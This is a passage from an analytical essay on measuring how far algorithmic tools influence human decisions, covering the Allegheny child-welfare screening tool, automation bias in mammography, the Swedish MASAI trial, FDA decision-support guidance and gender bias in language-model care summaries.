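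Splitting the data into subgroups leaves fewer cases in each, and testing many subgroups makes false alarms more likely. In Dane County, women received signature bonds in 79.1% of cases without the printout and 83.8% with it, while men received them in 73.6% without it and 71.8% with it. Imai and colleagues call the evidence of a gender difference suggestive, and they had only 400 women. They also looked at race, five age groups and several levels of risk. With 20 independent comparisons at the 5% level, we should expect one to look significant by chance, and correcting for this requires more cases. A regulator would do better to name the groups in advance, starting with people for whom the component is likely to fail.

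Asking the judge for a decision both before and after she sees the score shows how many decisions flip. It also reduces the sample needed, because each case serves as its own comparison. If 6% of decisions flip, half in each direction, showing that the average effect is below one percentage point takes about 6,500 cases in total instead of 91,000.

The experiment itself changes the pipeline. A judge who has already written down an answer may defend it, and so follow the score less than she would if she had seen it from the start. She might also change her mind on a second reading without a score, so the test needs some cases that she reads twice without ever seeing one. Mock files avoid the risk to real defendants, but they also remove the consequences of a mistake, which seem to be part of the reason judges in Kentucky follow recommendations.

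Assuming that the printout only ever moves a judge towards the recommendation narrows the range without any new data. The flip rate in Dane County then equals the rise in agreement, so the range from 0.4% to 51% becomes an estimate of 5.6%. The assumption is plausible for most cases, but it fails whenever a judge notices an old missed court date on the printout and sets bail despite a lenient recommendation. The trial's data cannot show how often that happens.

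To estimate how the PSA affected people who would or would not have offended, Imai and colleagues had to make a stronger assumption, that their data captured everything relevant the judge knew. They doubted this because defence lawyers sometimes mentioned a job or family ties at the hearing, so they tested how much the results would change if the assumption were false. In Utah, the researchers obtained the officers' affidavits and the other material the judge saw, which makes the assumption more credible. This was possible because there was no hearing, but few recruiters or caseworkers decide from a file that complete.

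If judges' habits carry over between cases with and without the score, the remedy is to randomise judges instead of cases, so that some always see the score and others never do. But judges differ in severity, so 500 decisions by one judge give less information than 500 decisions by 500 judges. The required sample grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of cases per judge and *r* is the share of variation in decisions due to differences between judges. With 500 cases per judge and an *r* of 2%, the factor is about 11. A 5-point margin then requires about 40 judges in each arm, and a 1-point margin about 1,000.

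## Child-welfare screening: what happened when scores were wrong

To study what people do when a tool's output is wrong, a researcher needs cases in which the displayed score differs from the one the software should have produced. A withholding test does not provide such cases, but Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, created some by accident in 2016 and 2017.

### From a phone call to an investigation

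When someone reports that a child may be in danger, a county worker called a screener decides whether to send an investigator to the family. The county calls each reported case a referral. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool turns county records about the people in a referral, including earlier welfare referrals and time in jail, into a score from 1 to 20. Allegheny County's Department of Human Services says on its web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* that the county has used the tool since August 2016 to "support, not replace" professional judgement.

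State law requires an investigation whenever a referral alleges abuse as the law defines it, so the tool can affect only the other referrals, most of which allege neglect. Allegheny County DHS (2024) notes that the county has discretion to dismiss these referrals. The screener reviews the allegation and the family's history, runs the tool and makes a recommendation, which a supervisor reviews. Investigators do not see the score.

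The first version of the tool predicted each child's chance of removal from home and chance of another referral. The screener saw the highest score for any child in the referral. If a child scored 18 or more for removal, the tool also showed a "mandatory screen-in" flag, and the screener needed a supervisor's approval to decide against investigating the family.

The current model predicts only removal. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) describes two defaults the county has built around it, although the exact cut-offs have changed over time. If a child is 16 or under, a score above 17 makes an investigation the default, and only a supervisor can override it. If no child is under 12, a score below 11 brings up a recommendation not to investigate, which the screener can reject without approval. The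 score itself is not shown on the screen in either case.

### The fault

Some database queries in the tool's first version returned zero instead of the real value, so the tool could miss part of a family's history. Most displayed scores were still close to correct. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones screeners had seen. They excluded families already under investigation and referrals that the county had to investigate, leaving 11,802 referrals.

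Among referrals with a displayed score of 11 to 15, screeners chose to investigate almost 60% of those whose score was too low and about 30% of the rest. If they had simply followed the number, referrals with the same displayed score would have had the same chance of an investigation whether or not the score was right. The results of the investigations suggest that screeners had good reason for their choices, since the county went on to provide services in more than half of the investigated cases with scores that were too low, compared with 15% of the other investigated cases.

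Screeners were worse at spotting scores that were too high than scores that were too low, except at the top of the scale. They investigated 66% of all referrals that displayed the mandatory flag and 57% of those that displayed it by mistake.

De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that screeners knew what the caller had said, could look up the records the tool had misread, and in many cases had learned to do the job without scores. A caseworker who relies on the hypothetical document sorter would find it harder to catch a mistake, because the mistake hides the page that would reveal it.

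As staff leave, fewer workers have experience of doing the job without the tool. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a study of child abuse hotline screening, found that less experienced workers' decisions matched the scores more closely than those of senior workers who had done the job before the tool arrived. Newer staff may rely on the score more, or their own judgments may happen to agree with it.

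### What the fault cannot settle

The same researchers studied the fault again in a second paper, also called *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022). They analysed 23,626 referrals from before and after the tool was introduced, using a regression that controlled for the month, the screener and the type of allegation. They found that other facts about a case partly predicted the size of the error, so the fault did not affect cases at random.

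Among referrals with the same correct score, those that displayed a score that was too low had about 1.7 times the odds of an investigation. The fault probably tended to affect more serious cases, since a lower score is very unlikely to have made screeners more willing to investigate, and these families were also more likely to receive services. The result therefore shows that screeners used information besides the score, but not how much the score influenced them. If low scores did discourage some investigations, the seriousness of the cases could have hidden that effect.

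Referrals with a wrongly displayed flag had about 2.4 times the odds of being investigated, compared with similar referrals that had no flag, and those investigations seemed less likely to lead to services. This hints at automation bias, but only 41 referrals had a wrongly displayed flag, and the result (*p* = 0.02) missed the 1% threshold that Fogliato and colleagues had set.

This is consistent with the earlier finding that screeners investigated a smaller share of wrongly flagged referrals (57%) than of flagged referrals overall (66%). Screeners can be more sceptical of wrong flags than of right ones and still investigate some families only because a flag appeared. To measure the flag's influence, a researcher has to compare wrongly flagged referrals with similar unflagged ones.

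The tool's introduction changed which referrals screeners investigated. They investigated 77% of referrals whose correct score called for a flag, up from 65%, and 49% of the rest, down from 61%. The rate for the first group was about the same whether or not the flag appeared on screen. Fogliato and colleagues note that most of these referrals still displayed fairly high scores, and suggest that the tool may have made screeners pay more attention to family history in general. If so, it influenced decisions even when its output was wrong.

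### Agreement and reliance

Matches between a screener's decisions and the tool's recommendations are the easiest thing to count, but they do not prove that the tool influenced the screener, as the objection to Colorado's presumption showed.

Suppose a tool and a screener are each right in 90% of cases and make their mistakes independently. Even if the screener never looks at the tool, she will agree with it 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A second screener adopts the displayed recommendation in a random 30% of cases and otherwise uses her own judgement, while a third always follows it. A tester then reverses the displayed recommendation in some randomly chosen cases.

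| Screener | Agreement with a genuine display | Agreement with a reversed display | Reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never looks at the tool | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| Follows it in 30% of cases | 87% | 43% | 30% |
| Always follows it | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If *A* is the rate of agreement with genuine displays and *B* the rate with reversed ones, then

reliance = *A* + *B* − 1

This works because *A* is the chance that the screener makes the decision the tool really recommended when the display shows that recommendation, and 1 − *B* is the chance that she makes the same decision when the display shows the opposite. The difference is the effect of changing the display. The tester doesn't need to know whether the screener or the tool was right. If screeners sometimes react against the tool, the formula gives the net effect.

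Agreement with genuine displays barely distinguishes the first two screeners (82% and 87%), but the reversed displays separate them clearly (18% and 43%).

A withholding test would also tell them apart. Hiding the tool from the second screener would change only about 5% of her decisions, because she would usually reach the same answer without it. That 5% measures the tool's influence while it works as it does now, whereas the 30% measures how exposed her decisions are if it breaks. A supplier could truthfully report the 5% to a regulator even though the tool's errors would often get through.

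### Comparing screeners with the score alone

Research on race and the Allegheny tool shows how easy it is to confuse disagreement with a lack of influence. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared screeners' decisions with those the tool would have made alone. County staff then told the researchers that the county's own analysis used different data and exclusions, and sent them a new dataset. The researchers published the new results as an *Extended Analysis* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022).

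| Share of children investigated (new data) | Black children | White children | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Screeners with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Score alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

The main finding held after the change of data, since the original gap was also larger for the score alone (20 points) than for screeners who used it (9 points). But the score alone, which had looked 4.5 points more accurate than the screeners, now looked 2 points less accurate, so Stapleton and colleagues withdrew any conclusion about which was better.

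Screeners departed from the score. A post about the study by the research lab GroupLens (2022) quotes one who thought that a prison term ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today". But the gap of 7.1 points is close to the 7.8 points from before the tool existed. The 10.8-point difference between screeners and the score alone therefore measures how far they disagreed with it, and is little evidence of what the score changed.

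Rittenhouse and colleagues object that the comparison with the score alone is "purely theoretical", because the county never meant the tool to work without people. They compared 79,725 referrals from before and after the county introduced the tool and found that the racial gap in investigations fell by 3.3 percentage points, from 10.9. The gap fell by 6 points among the highest-scoring referrals, where an investigation is usually the default.

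Two of these three authors helped develop the tool. Their estimate also assumes that the gap would have stayed the same without it. In their yearly figures, the overall gap narrowed when the tool was introduced and then partly widened again, though the gap among high-risk referrals stayed narrower. Over a shorter period, Fogliato and colleagues found a gap of 9 points both before and after the tool's introduction. The tool seems to have narrowed the gap by a few points at most, and possibly not at all.

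### A trial in which agreement did not change

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial of a similar tool in a large Colorado county. For 17 months, teams of about five workers met each weekday morning to decide which families to investigate. The trial included 4,681 children, and the teams could see the score for a random half of households. The score summarised family history but did not take the new allegation into account, and it came with no default decision.

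The teams investigated about 30% of referrals, and seeing the score did not change that share. The chance of an investigation was almost unrelated to the score whether or not they could see it. In Dane County, the score's influence showed up as a rise in agreement, and by that measure this tool had no influence.

Yet the children seem to have fared better. When teams had access to the score, children later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries (*p* = 0.068), and an index of six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment was 0.05 standard deviations lower (*p* = 0.046). This evidence is only suggestive, because Grimon and Mills specified the six measures in advance but not the index, and none of the six was significant at the 5% level on its own.

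Teams with access to the score apparently carried out the same number of investigations but chose different children. Investigators, who did not see the score, found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when the team had access to the score, compared with 6% when it did not. The children teams decided not to investigate also came to somewhat less harm afterwards, which suggests the teams had become better at recognising who could safely be left alone.

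The teams' notes give some evidence of how this happened. Workers wrote down the score in at least 73% of the discussions where it was available. In those discussions, they mentioned siblings or custody 4 percentage points more often and used more words about timing, such as "new" and "prior". Grimon and Mills suggest that the score quickly summarized the family's past, which left more time to consider what had changed. They cannot rule out that any number, even a meaningless one, would have had the same effect by reminding people to think about history.

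*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. Workers paid attention to very high and very low scores, ignored those in the middle, and explained away disagreements with the score by pointing to the algorithm's emphasis on old data. They rarely changed a decision to match the score. The Colorado trial suggests that a score can change which families get a visit without bringing decisions closer to the score, so such transcripts may not show that a tool has little influence, though a supplier might cite them as proof.

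### Planting errors on purpose

Showing some teams a random number would reveal whether the score's value matters. But in live cases, a falsely low score could leave a child in danger, and a falsely high one could send an investigator to a family that doesn't need one. De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that a randomised trial of wrong scores "would not be ethically feasible". Families could also hardly consent to such a trial, because those the agency doesn't investigate often never learn that anyone reported them.

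Planting false scores also poses practical problems. Screeners who know that some scores are false may check every score more carefully, and those who find out later may stop trusting the tool. The planted errors also have to resemble real ones. Screeners can easily catch a score of 20 for a family with no history, but they might miss a 9 that should have been 14.

A safer method is to give screeners closed cases with altered scores, as researchers have given radiologists wrong suggestions about mammograms. But as with mock files for judges, screeners may behave differently when their decisions have no real consequences. An agency could also show screeners a wrong score in a live case, record their first decision, and give them the correct score before anyone acts on that decision. This would delay urgent cases, and screeners would soon learn to expect the correction.

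Agencies can also prepare to learn from unintended faults. Researchers could study the one in Allegheny because the county disclosed it and still had the scores that screeners had seen. But neither the researchers nor the county could reproduce the fault, so they could not work out which families it would have affected before the tool came into use. An agency would have a better chance of reproducing a fault if it stored every displayed score with the exact inputs and software version that produced it.

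## AI in mammography: suggestions, reading order and triage

Researchers have tested how radiologists respond to wrong suggestions about old mammograms, which are X-rays of the breast. These tests endanger no one, but running the same kind of test on live child-welfare cases would be unethical. Mammography also allows a comparison between positions in a pipeline, because similar software can suggest an answer while the radiologist reads, give a second opinion after she has reached her own, or sort the images and determine how many radiologists look at each one.

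### Deliberately wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of suspicion that helps determine whether a woman needs further tests. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each mammogram. Its suggestions were right for all of the first 10 mammograms and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

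| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were correct more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but still misread most of those mammograms.

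The last column is close to the measure of reliance used for the Allegheny screeners, since it estimates how much a different display changes the answer. The estimate is inexact because the right and wrong suggestions came with different mammograms, and the 12 with wrong suggestions may have been harder to read.

The experiment also had no round without suggestions, so it can't show how accurate the radiologists would have been alone. If the very experienced group would have been right 65% of the time, wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by about 20 points and right ones raised it by 17. If they would have been right 80% of the time, wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by about 35 points and right ones barely raised it. The results show how vulnerable radiologists are to the software's errors, but not how much it influences them when it works normally. Ten correct suggestions in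 a row may also have encouraged the radiologists to trust the software.

### When the software misses a cancer

A newer experiment used a commercial product and errors that the product had actually made. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had ten readers from the British screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, interpret 60 cases without AI and then, six weeks later, with it. The researchers deliberately chose many cases that the software got wrong, including 14 cancers it had missed and 14 false alarms.

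On the 14 cancers the software missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) fell from 71% without the software to 39% with it. But on the software's false alarms, their median specificity (the share of cancer-free cases they correctly cleared) rose from 21% to 39%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked something suspicious without the software. Only two did so with the software, which had placed three marks on the image but scored none of them above 35 out of 100. Perhaps the low scores reassured them.

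Eye-tracking cameras recorded fewer fixations on the missed cancers, 0.44 per second with AI compared with 0.47 without it. This change is small compared with the drop in sensitivity, so the readers may also have looked at the right spot and dismissed it. All of them read the cases without AI first, and no group read them twice without it, so some of the changes could come from reading the same images again.

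The mix of cases also matters. In this test, 14 of the 20 cases that the software cleared contained cancer. Suppose instead that a programme screens 10,000 women, 50 of whom have cancer, and that the software clears 9,000 of them, including five with cancer. Only one in 1,800 of the cleared women then has cancer, so a radiologist takes a reasonable risk by spending less time on their images. Taib and colleagues measured what happens when the software wrongly clears a case, but their test cannot show how often that would happen in ordinary screening.

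### Whether the reader or the software goes first

Anchoring is one reason the timing of a suggestion might matter. A radiologist who sees "category 4" before studying the image may start from that category, look for reasons to move away from it, and stop at the first category she can defend. If she reads the image first, she starts from her own category.

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of when AI findings are shown, with 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays of animals. In one arrangement the radiologists saw the AI's findings from the start, and in the other they had to record a provisional answer first. Those who recorded an answer first agreed with the AI less often, whether or not it was right. They took no longer, but they were less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI.

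Delaying the display therefore seems to reduce reliance on good advice as well as bad. Suppose a radiologist and the software disagree about 100 images, and the delay reduces how often she switches to the software's answer from 60% to 40%. If the software is right about 70 of the images, she misses 14 good corrections and avoids 6 bad ones. If it is right about only 30, she misses 6 good corrections and avoids 14 bad ones. Whether patients benefit depends on which of the two is right more often when they disagree.

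In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane nevertheless advises trainees to form their own reading before opening the AI's output, and says this is the protection against anchoring that takes the least effort. This is his opinion as a breast radiologist, not an experimental finding.

A screening programme can go further and keep the AI's result from the radiologists until they have finished. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a study in which two radiologists read each examination without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's risk score was high enough, the case went to a conference of doctors even when neither radiologist had selected it. The AI's result could not anchor the first two readings, but it might still anchor the doctors at the conference, because a case that neither radiologist selected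 can only have come from the software.

### What raises or lowers reliance

Experience protects readers against AI errors more in some tasks than in others. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulging blood vessels in 20 brain scans, with and without AI. When the AI raised false alarms, the share of readings in which inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable fell from 63% to 23%. Among very experienced readers, it stayed at 63%. Each percentage rests on just 30 readings, but the result contrasts with mammography, where very experienced radiologists were still vulnerable. A Milan study summarised in AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider* found that radiologists followed deliberately wrong AI advice about mammograms in roughly a third of cases.

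Clinicians seem to depend more on AI when a case is hard, and warnings do not reliably prevent this. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, an AI assistant for pathologists improved their results overall but led them to follow wrong suggestions on hard cases. Clinicians who read chest X-rays followed wrong advice even after researchers told them the system was unreliable.

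These experiments mostly concern images, but *Automation bias: a systematic review* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2012) covers 74 studies from several fields. In a pooled subset of those studies, wrong advice from decision-support software raised the risk of a wrong decision by about 26% compared with having no software. That is a much smaller effect than in the mammography experiments, although most of the software was older and simpler. The review lists training, accountability and showing information instead of a recommendation among the measures that might help.

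There is still little evidence that training protects physicians from wrong AI advice. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) cites a trial in which wrong advice from a language model misled physicians even though they had been trained in AI literacy. Without a comparison with untrained physicians, the trial cannot show whether the training helped.

Opinions are also mixed on whether explanations help. In RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Accuracy*, Dratsch suggested showing the probability of each output and teaching users how the system reasons, but his experiment tested neither idea. Pesapane warns that a map highlighting the part of an image that affected the AI's answer can make a wrong answer more convincing. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from many fields and found no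 significant benefit from adding explanations or confidence levels.

Their main result is that, on average, people working with AI were more accurate than people alone but less accurate than whichever of the two was better on its own. Combining them tended to help when people were more accurate than the AI and to hurt when the AI was more accurate. One would expect that loss if people often overrule advice they would do better to follow.

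Sánchez describes an extreme case, a trial in which physicians with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, those without it scored 74%, and the model alone scored 92%. If physicians had adopted the model's answers most of the time, their scores should have been much closer to 92%. A very accurate component can therefore have much less influence than a supposed AI with a 30% error rate, so a supplier cannot infer from its tool's accuracy how closely clinicians will follow it.

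### The Swedish triage trial

In triage, the software affects a decision before any radiologist has formed a view. Sweden's screening programme normally has two radiologists read every mammogram. In the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI), researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this double reading or to AI-supported screening. In the AI-supported group, the software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a 10 (AusDoc, *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*). The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

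*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found at screening. The final results concern *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next round, or within two years of the last round. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the rates, and Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the counts.

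| | AI-supported screening | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings. Women who turned out not to have cancer were recalled about equally often, 772 times with AI and 765 times without.

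The interval-cancer result is encouraging but weaker than the headline "12% fewer" suggests. The rates were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers had set out to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and narrowly did. The trial therefore supports the claim that AI-supported screening leaves at most slightly more cancers to surface later, and it may well leave fewer.

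Sensitivity, calculated as the share of all diagnosed cancers that were found at screening rather than in the interval between screenings, rose from 73.8% to 80.5%. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers, so doctors diagnosed 65 more cancers in total. Random assignment should have made the two groups nearly alike, so most of the 65 extra diagnoses probably correspond to cancers not yet found in the other group. Some would have appeared later and been harder to treat. Others might never have caused trouble, and finding them exposes women to unnecessary treatment. Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or this kind of overdiagnosis.

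The trial also tested several changes together. Removing the second reader can hardly have found more cancers by itself, so the gain probably came from the marks or from radiologists taking extra care over images with high scores. To separate these effects, researchers would need another group in which the software assigned the readers but did not mark the images. The trial took place only in Sweden, and Diagnostic Imaging (2026) notes that it used mammography equipment from a single manufacturer.

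### Large influence that helps patients

The AI in MASAI greatly changed how the programme worked. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of examinations went to a single reader, so the software removed a second radiologist who would otherwise have looked at those images. The trial's results suggest that women were, on the whole, better off.

With the same AI, radiologists recalled 2.09% of women, compared with 1.94% without it, a difference of 0.15 percentage points (90% confidence interval about 0.01 to 0.29). An equivalence test with a margin of one percentage point would easily classify this effect as negligible. That margin is strict for a benefits office that grants 70% of claims, but far too loose when only about one woman in fifty is recalled. Comparing recall rates can also miss changes in which women are recalled. With AI, the radiologists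 found 29% more cancers with hardly any more recalls, which suggests that they recalled partly different women.

Even if the AI benefits women on average, it can also harm some of them. It may have given one woman's images a score of 7, so that only one radiologist read them and missed a cancer that a second would have caught, while its marks helped radiologists find cancers in several other women. A programme could look for such missed cancers by sending a random sample of the images with scores from 1 to 9 to a second radiologist who does not know the first one's answer. This withholding test of the triage step needs a large sample because cancers are so rare among those images.

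Sorting can also change how carefully radiologists look. Jeremy Wolfe, a Harvard professor quoted by Diagnostic Imaging (2025), points out that readers miss more disease when it is rarer. Suppose 50 of 10,000 women have cancer and the software puts 40 of them in a high-risk group of 1,000. Then 4% of that group have cancer, but only about 0.1% of the other 9,000 women do. Even if the score is hidden, a radiologist who knows she is the only reader can infer that it was below 10 and may look less carefully.

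A component's influence is a reason to check it, even when the component helps. If a software update began giving 9s to images that deserved 10s, some women would lose their second reader and no radiologist would see anything unusual. A law that regulates influential components can require monitoring for that kind of error without implying that the component is harmful. The hypothetical document sorter, by contrast, has a small average effect but seriously harms people with handwritten papers.

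### Performance without AI after months of use

A withholding test can mislead when judges carry habits from cases with a score to cases without one. Long use of a component can also distort the test, because people may lose a skill or stop practising it while they rely on the software.

Colonoscopy provides some evidence. In this examination, a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can flag them on the video as she works. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced such a tool. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

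The decline is larger than chance would easily explain, but the study had no comparison group of centres that never adopted AI. The patients examined without AI after its introduction may also have differed from those examined before. Critics pointed out that the centres did nearly twice as many colonoscopies in the later period, so tired or hurried doctors might have found fewer adenomas whatever software they used. Three months is a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill they had practised on thousands of patients. They may instead have got used to waiting for the AI to flag adenomas, a habit that could disappear faster than a lost skill would return. Sánchez classes such findings as coming from single or design-limited studies, which do not establish how large or lasting the effect is.

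Even an uncertain loss of skill complicates a withholding test. Suppose doctors at a clinic find adenomas in 28% of patients before they have AI and in 38% with it. After a year of routine use, they find them in only 22% when the AI is off.

| Comparison | Calculation | Apparent effect of the AI |
|---|---|---|
| With AI, compared with before its introduction | 38% − 28% | 10 points |
| With AI, compared with switching it off after a year | 38% − 22% | 16 points |

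A withholding test after a year would give 16 points, which is the effect a manager should expect from an outage next week. It overstates what the clinic gained by buying the software, which is 10 points. The test can also understate the gain. If doctors had learned from the flags to recognise flat adenomas, they might find them in 33% of patients without the AI, and the test would show an effect of only 5 points. The tool would have changed how everyone worked, and for that reason its supplier could report a small influence.

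An agency can separate changes in skill from changes in staff, patients and workload by measuring performance before introducing the component and keeping some clinics without it for a while. An agency that has already used a component for years can only estimate what would happen if it switched the component off now.

### The US exemption for clinical decision support

American law exempts some medical software from regulation as a medical device, and here too the exemption depends partly on how much the user relies on the software. Congress created the exemption in 2016, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its interpretation in guidance issued in January 2026. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) lists the guidance as final, although such guidance isn't legally binding. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) transcribes the 29 January version, which made a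 minor correction to the 6 January one.

Software must meet four criteria to be exempt. First, it must not be intended to analyse a medical image or a signal such as a heart trace. Second, it must work with medical information, such as test results or guidelines. Third, it must support a health professional's judgement instead of replacing or directing it. Fourth, it must let the professional "independently review the basis" of its recommendations, because the maker must not intend the professional to rely primarily on them.

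The first criterion excludes every AI described above that reads mammograms, regardless of where it sits in the pipeline or how often radiologists ignore it. Like the EU's rule on profiling, this criterion is easy to check because it concerns what the software does, and an inspector needs to know only what goes into the software.

The fourth criterion comes closer to influence, but it concerns what a clinician could do with the information she receives. The FDA recommends that the maker describe the software's required inputs, its logic, the data behind it and the results of validation studies, and that the software flag missing patient information. In one example from the guidance, a tool uses a woman's latest mammography report to list follow-up options. It is a regulated device, even though it doesn't process the image, because the clinician can't tell which inputs it used or which mattered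 most.

An inspector can check most of this from the screen and the label. The guidance adds makers may in some cases need usability testing, but it doesn't ask for a comparison of clinicians' decisions with and without the software. California's rule on hiring tools is stricter in requiring the reviewer to analyse the output. The radiologists in the Dratsch experiment had the mammogram in front of them and still adopted many wrong categories, so access to the evidence does not guarantee an independent review.

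The FDA does take automation bias into account. It reasons that people rely more on software when they have little time, so software for urgent decisions cannot meet the fourth criterion. A tool that estimates someone's risk of heart trouble in the next 24 hours is a device, while one that estimates longer-term risk from ordinary test results may go unregulated. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) criticizes the FDA for still not explaining when a decision counts as time-critical. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) adds that the agency cites only one article, from 2004, to support its concern about automation bias. Newer experiments would support that concern better, though most tested experience or wrong advice, not time pressure.

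The 2026 guidance is more lenient in other respects. The FDA previously wanted software to offer more than one option. It now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. This makes sense medically, but a single recommendation anchors clinicians more strongly than a list does.

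On 1 April 2026, the FDA refused to exempt several kinds of radiology AI, including triage software, from the review in which a maker shows that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. A petition made on behalf of the company Harrison.ai had asked for the exemption. According to Carey, in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, the petition argued that radiologists would readily notice changes that made the software less safe or effective, because they look at the images themselves. The FDA replied that a doctor reading a screening mammogram often can't tell a true alarm from a false one without a biopsy, and that the true answer may stay unknown until after the software has contributed to a misdiagnosis.

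The FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that turns a radiologist's written findings into a draft summary with a specific diagnostic recommendation, provided that a professional reviews and finalises the draft. If the software also analysed the image, it would be a regulated device. A doctor who receives only the summary would have to check the original findings to notice that the software had left one out.

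## Language-model summaries and rankings in social care and hiring

Social workers, like some doctors, often see only a summary of a person's records. An older person's care record can span decades and be too long to read before a visit, so some care services in Britain and the United States condense it with language models, which are software that generates text. Employers can use the same kind of software to summarise or rank job applications. Both tasks can look like preparation because a person makes the decision afterwards.

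### The same needs, described for a man and a woman

Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, tested whether changing only a person's gender changes the summary. The study used 617 descriptions of older people's needs, written by social workers for a London council between 2010 and 2020. A model rewrote each description to swap only the person's gender, so that Mrs Smith became Mr Smith or the reverse. Four models then summarised both versions at six length settings, producing 29,616 summaries.

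Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024, showed no significant gender differences on any measure. Two models from 2019, BART and T5, showed some. The largest differences came from Google's Gemma, which is about the same age and size as Llama 3.

| Word in Gemma's summaries | Uses for women | Uses for men |
|---|---|---|
| "text" | 5,042 | 2,726 |
| "despite" | 753 | 478 |
| "unable" | 276 | 373 |
| "complex" | 105 | 167 |
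| "disabled" | 1 | 18 |

The word "text" is so common in the women's summaries because Gemma often began them with a phrase like "The text describes Mrs Smith's care needs", whereas it described men's needs directly. Gemma wrote that some men had a "complex medical history" but that women with identical records had only a "medical history". In one pair of summaries, it wrote that the man had been treated for delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, and that the woman had been treated for "subsequent health complications".

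Most of these differences came from omission. Rickman searched the summaries from all four models for 54 medical terms and found only 18 cases where a summary included a diagnosis that was missing from the record. An inspector who checked each sentence against the record would therefore find little wrong, since "health complications" is accurate but incomplete. The inspector would have to compare the two versions to see the problem.

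The study measured summaries, not care decisions. Rickman argues that playing down women's needs could lead to slower or less generous care, and that it would be optimistic to expect a visit in person to correct the first impression completely. That is plausible, but it depends on the reader. Suppose a model plays down a serious need in 50 of 1,000 women's summaries. If care managers who read those 50 offer too little help in one case out of ten, five women get too little help because of the wording. If the managers always reassess people from scratch, none do. Swapping genders can help to estimate how many summaries play down a need, but measuring how often that leads managers to offer too little help requires an experiment with readers.

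The word counts are also a poor guide to individual cases. BART used "unwise" 12 times for women and 5 times for men, a difference that is not statistically significant. Yet Rickman points out that a single sentence saying a woman makes unwise decisions could lead a professional to treat her differently from an identical man whose summary leaves it out.

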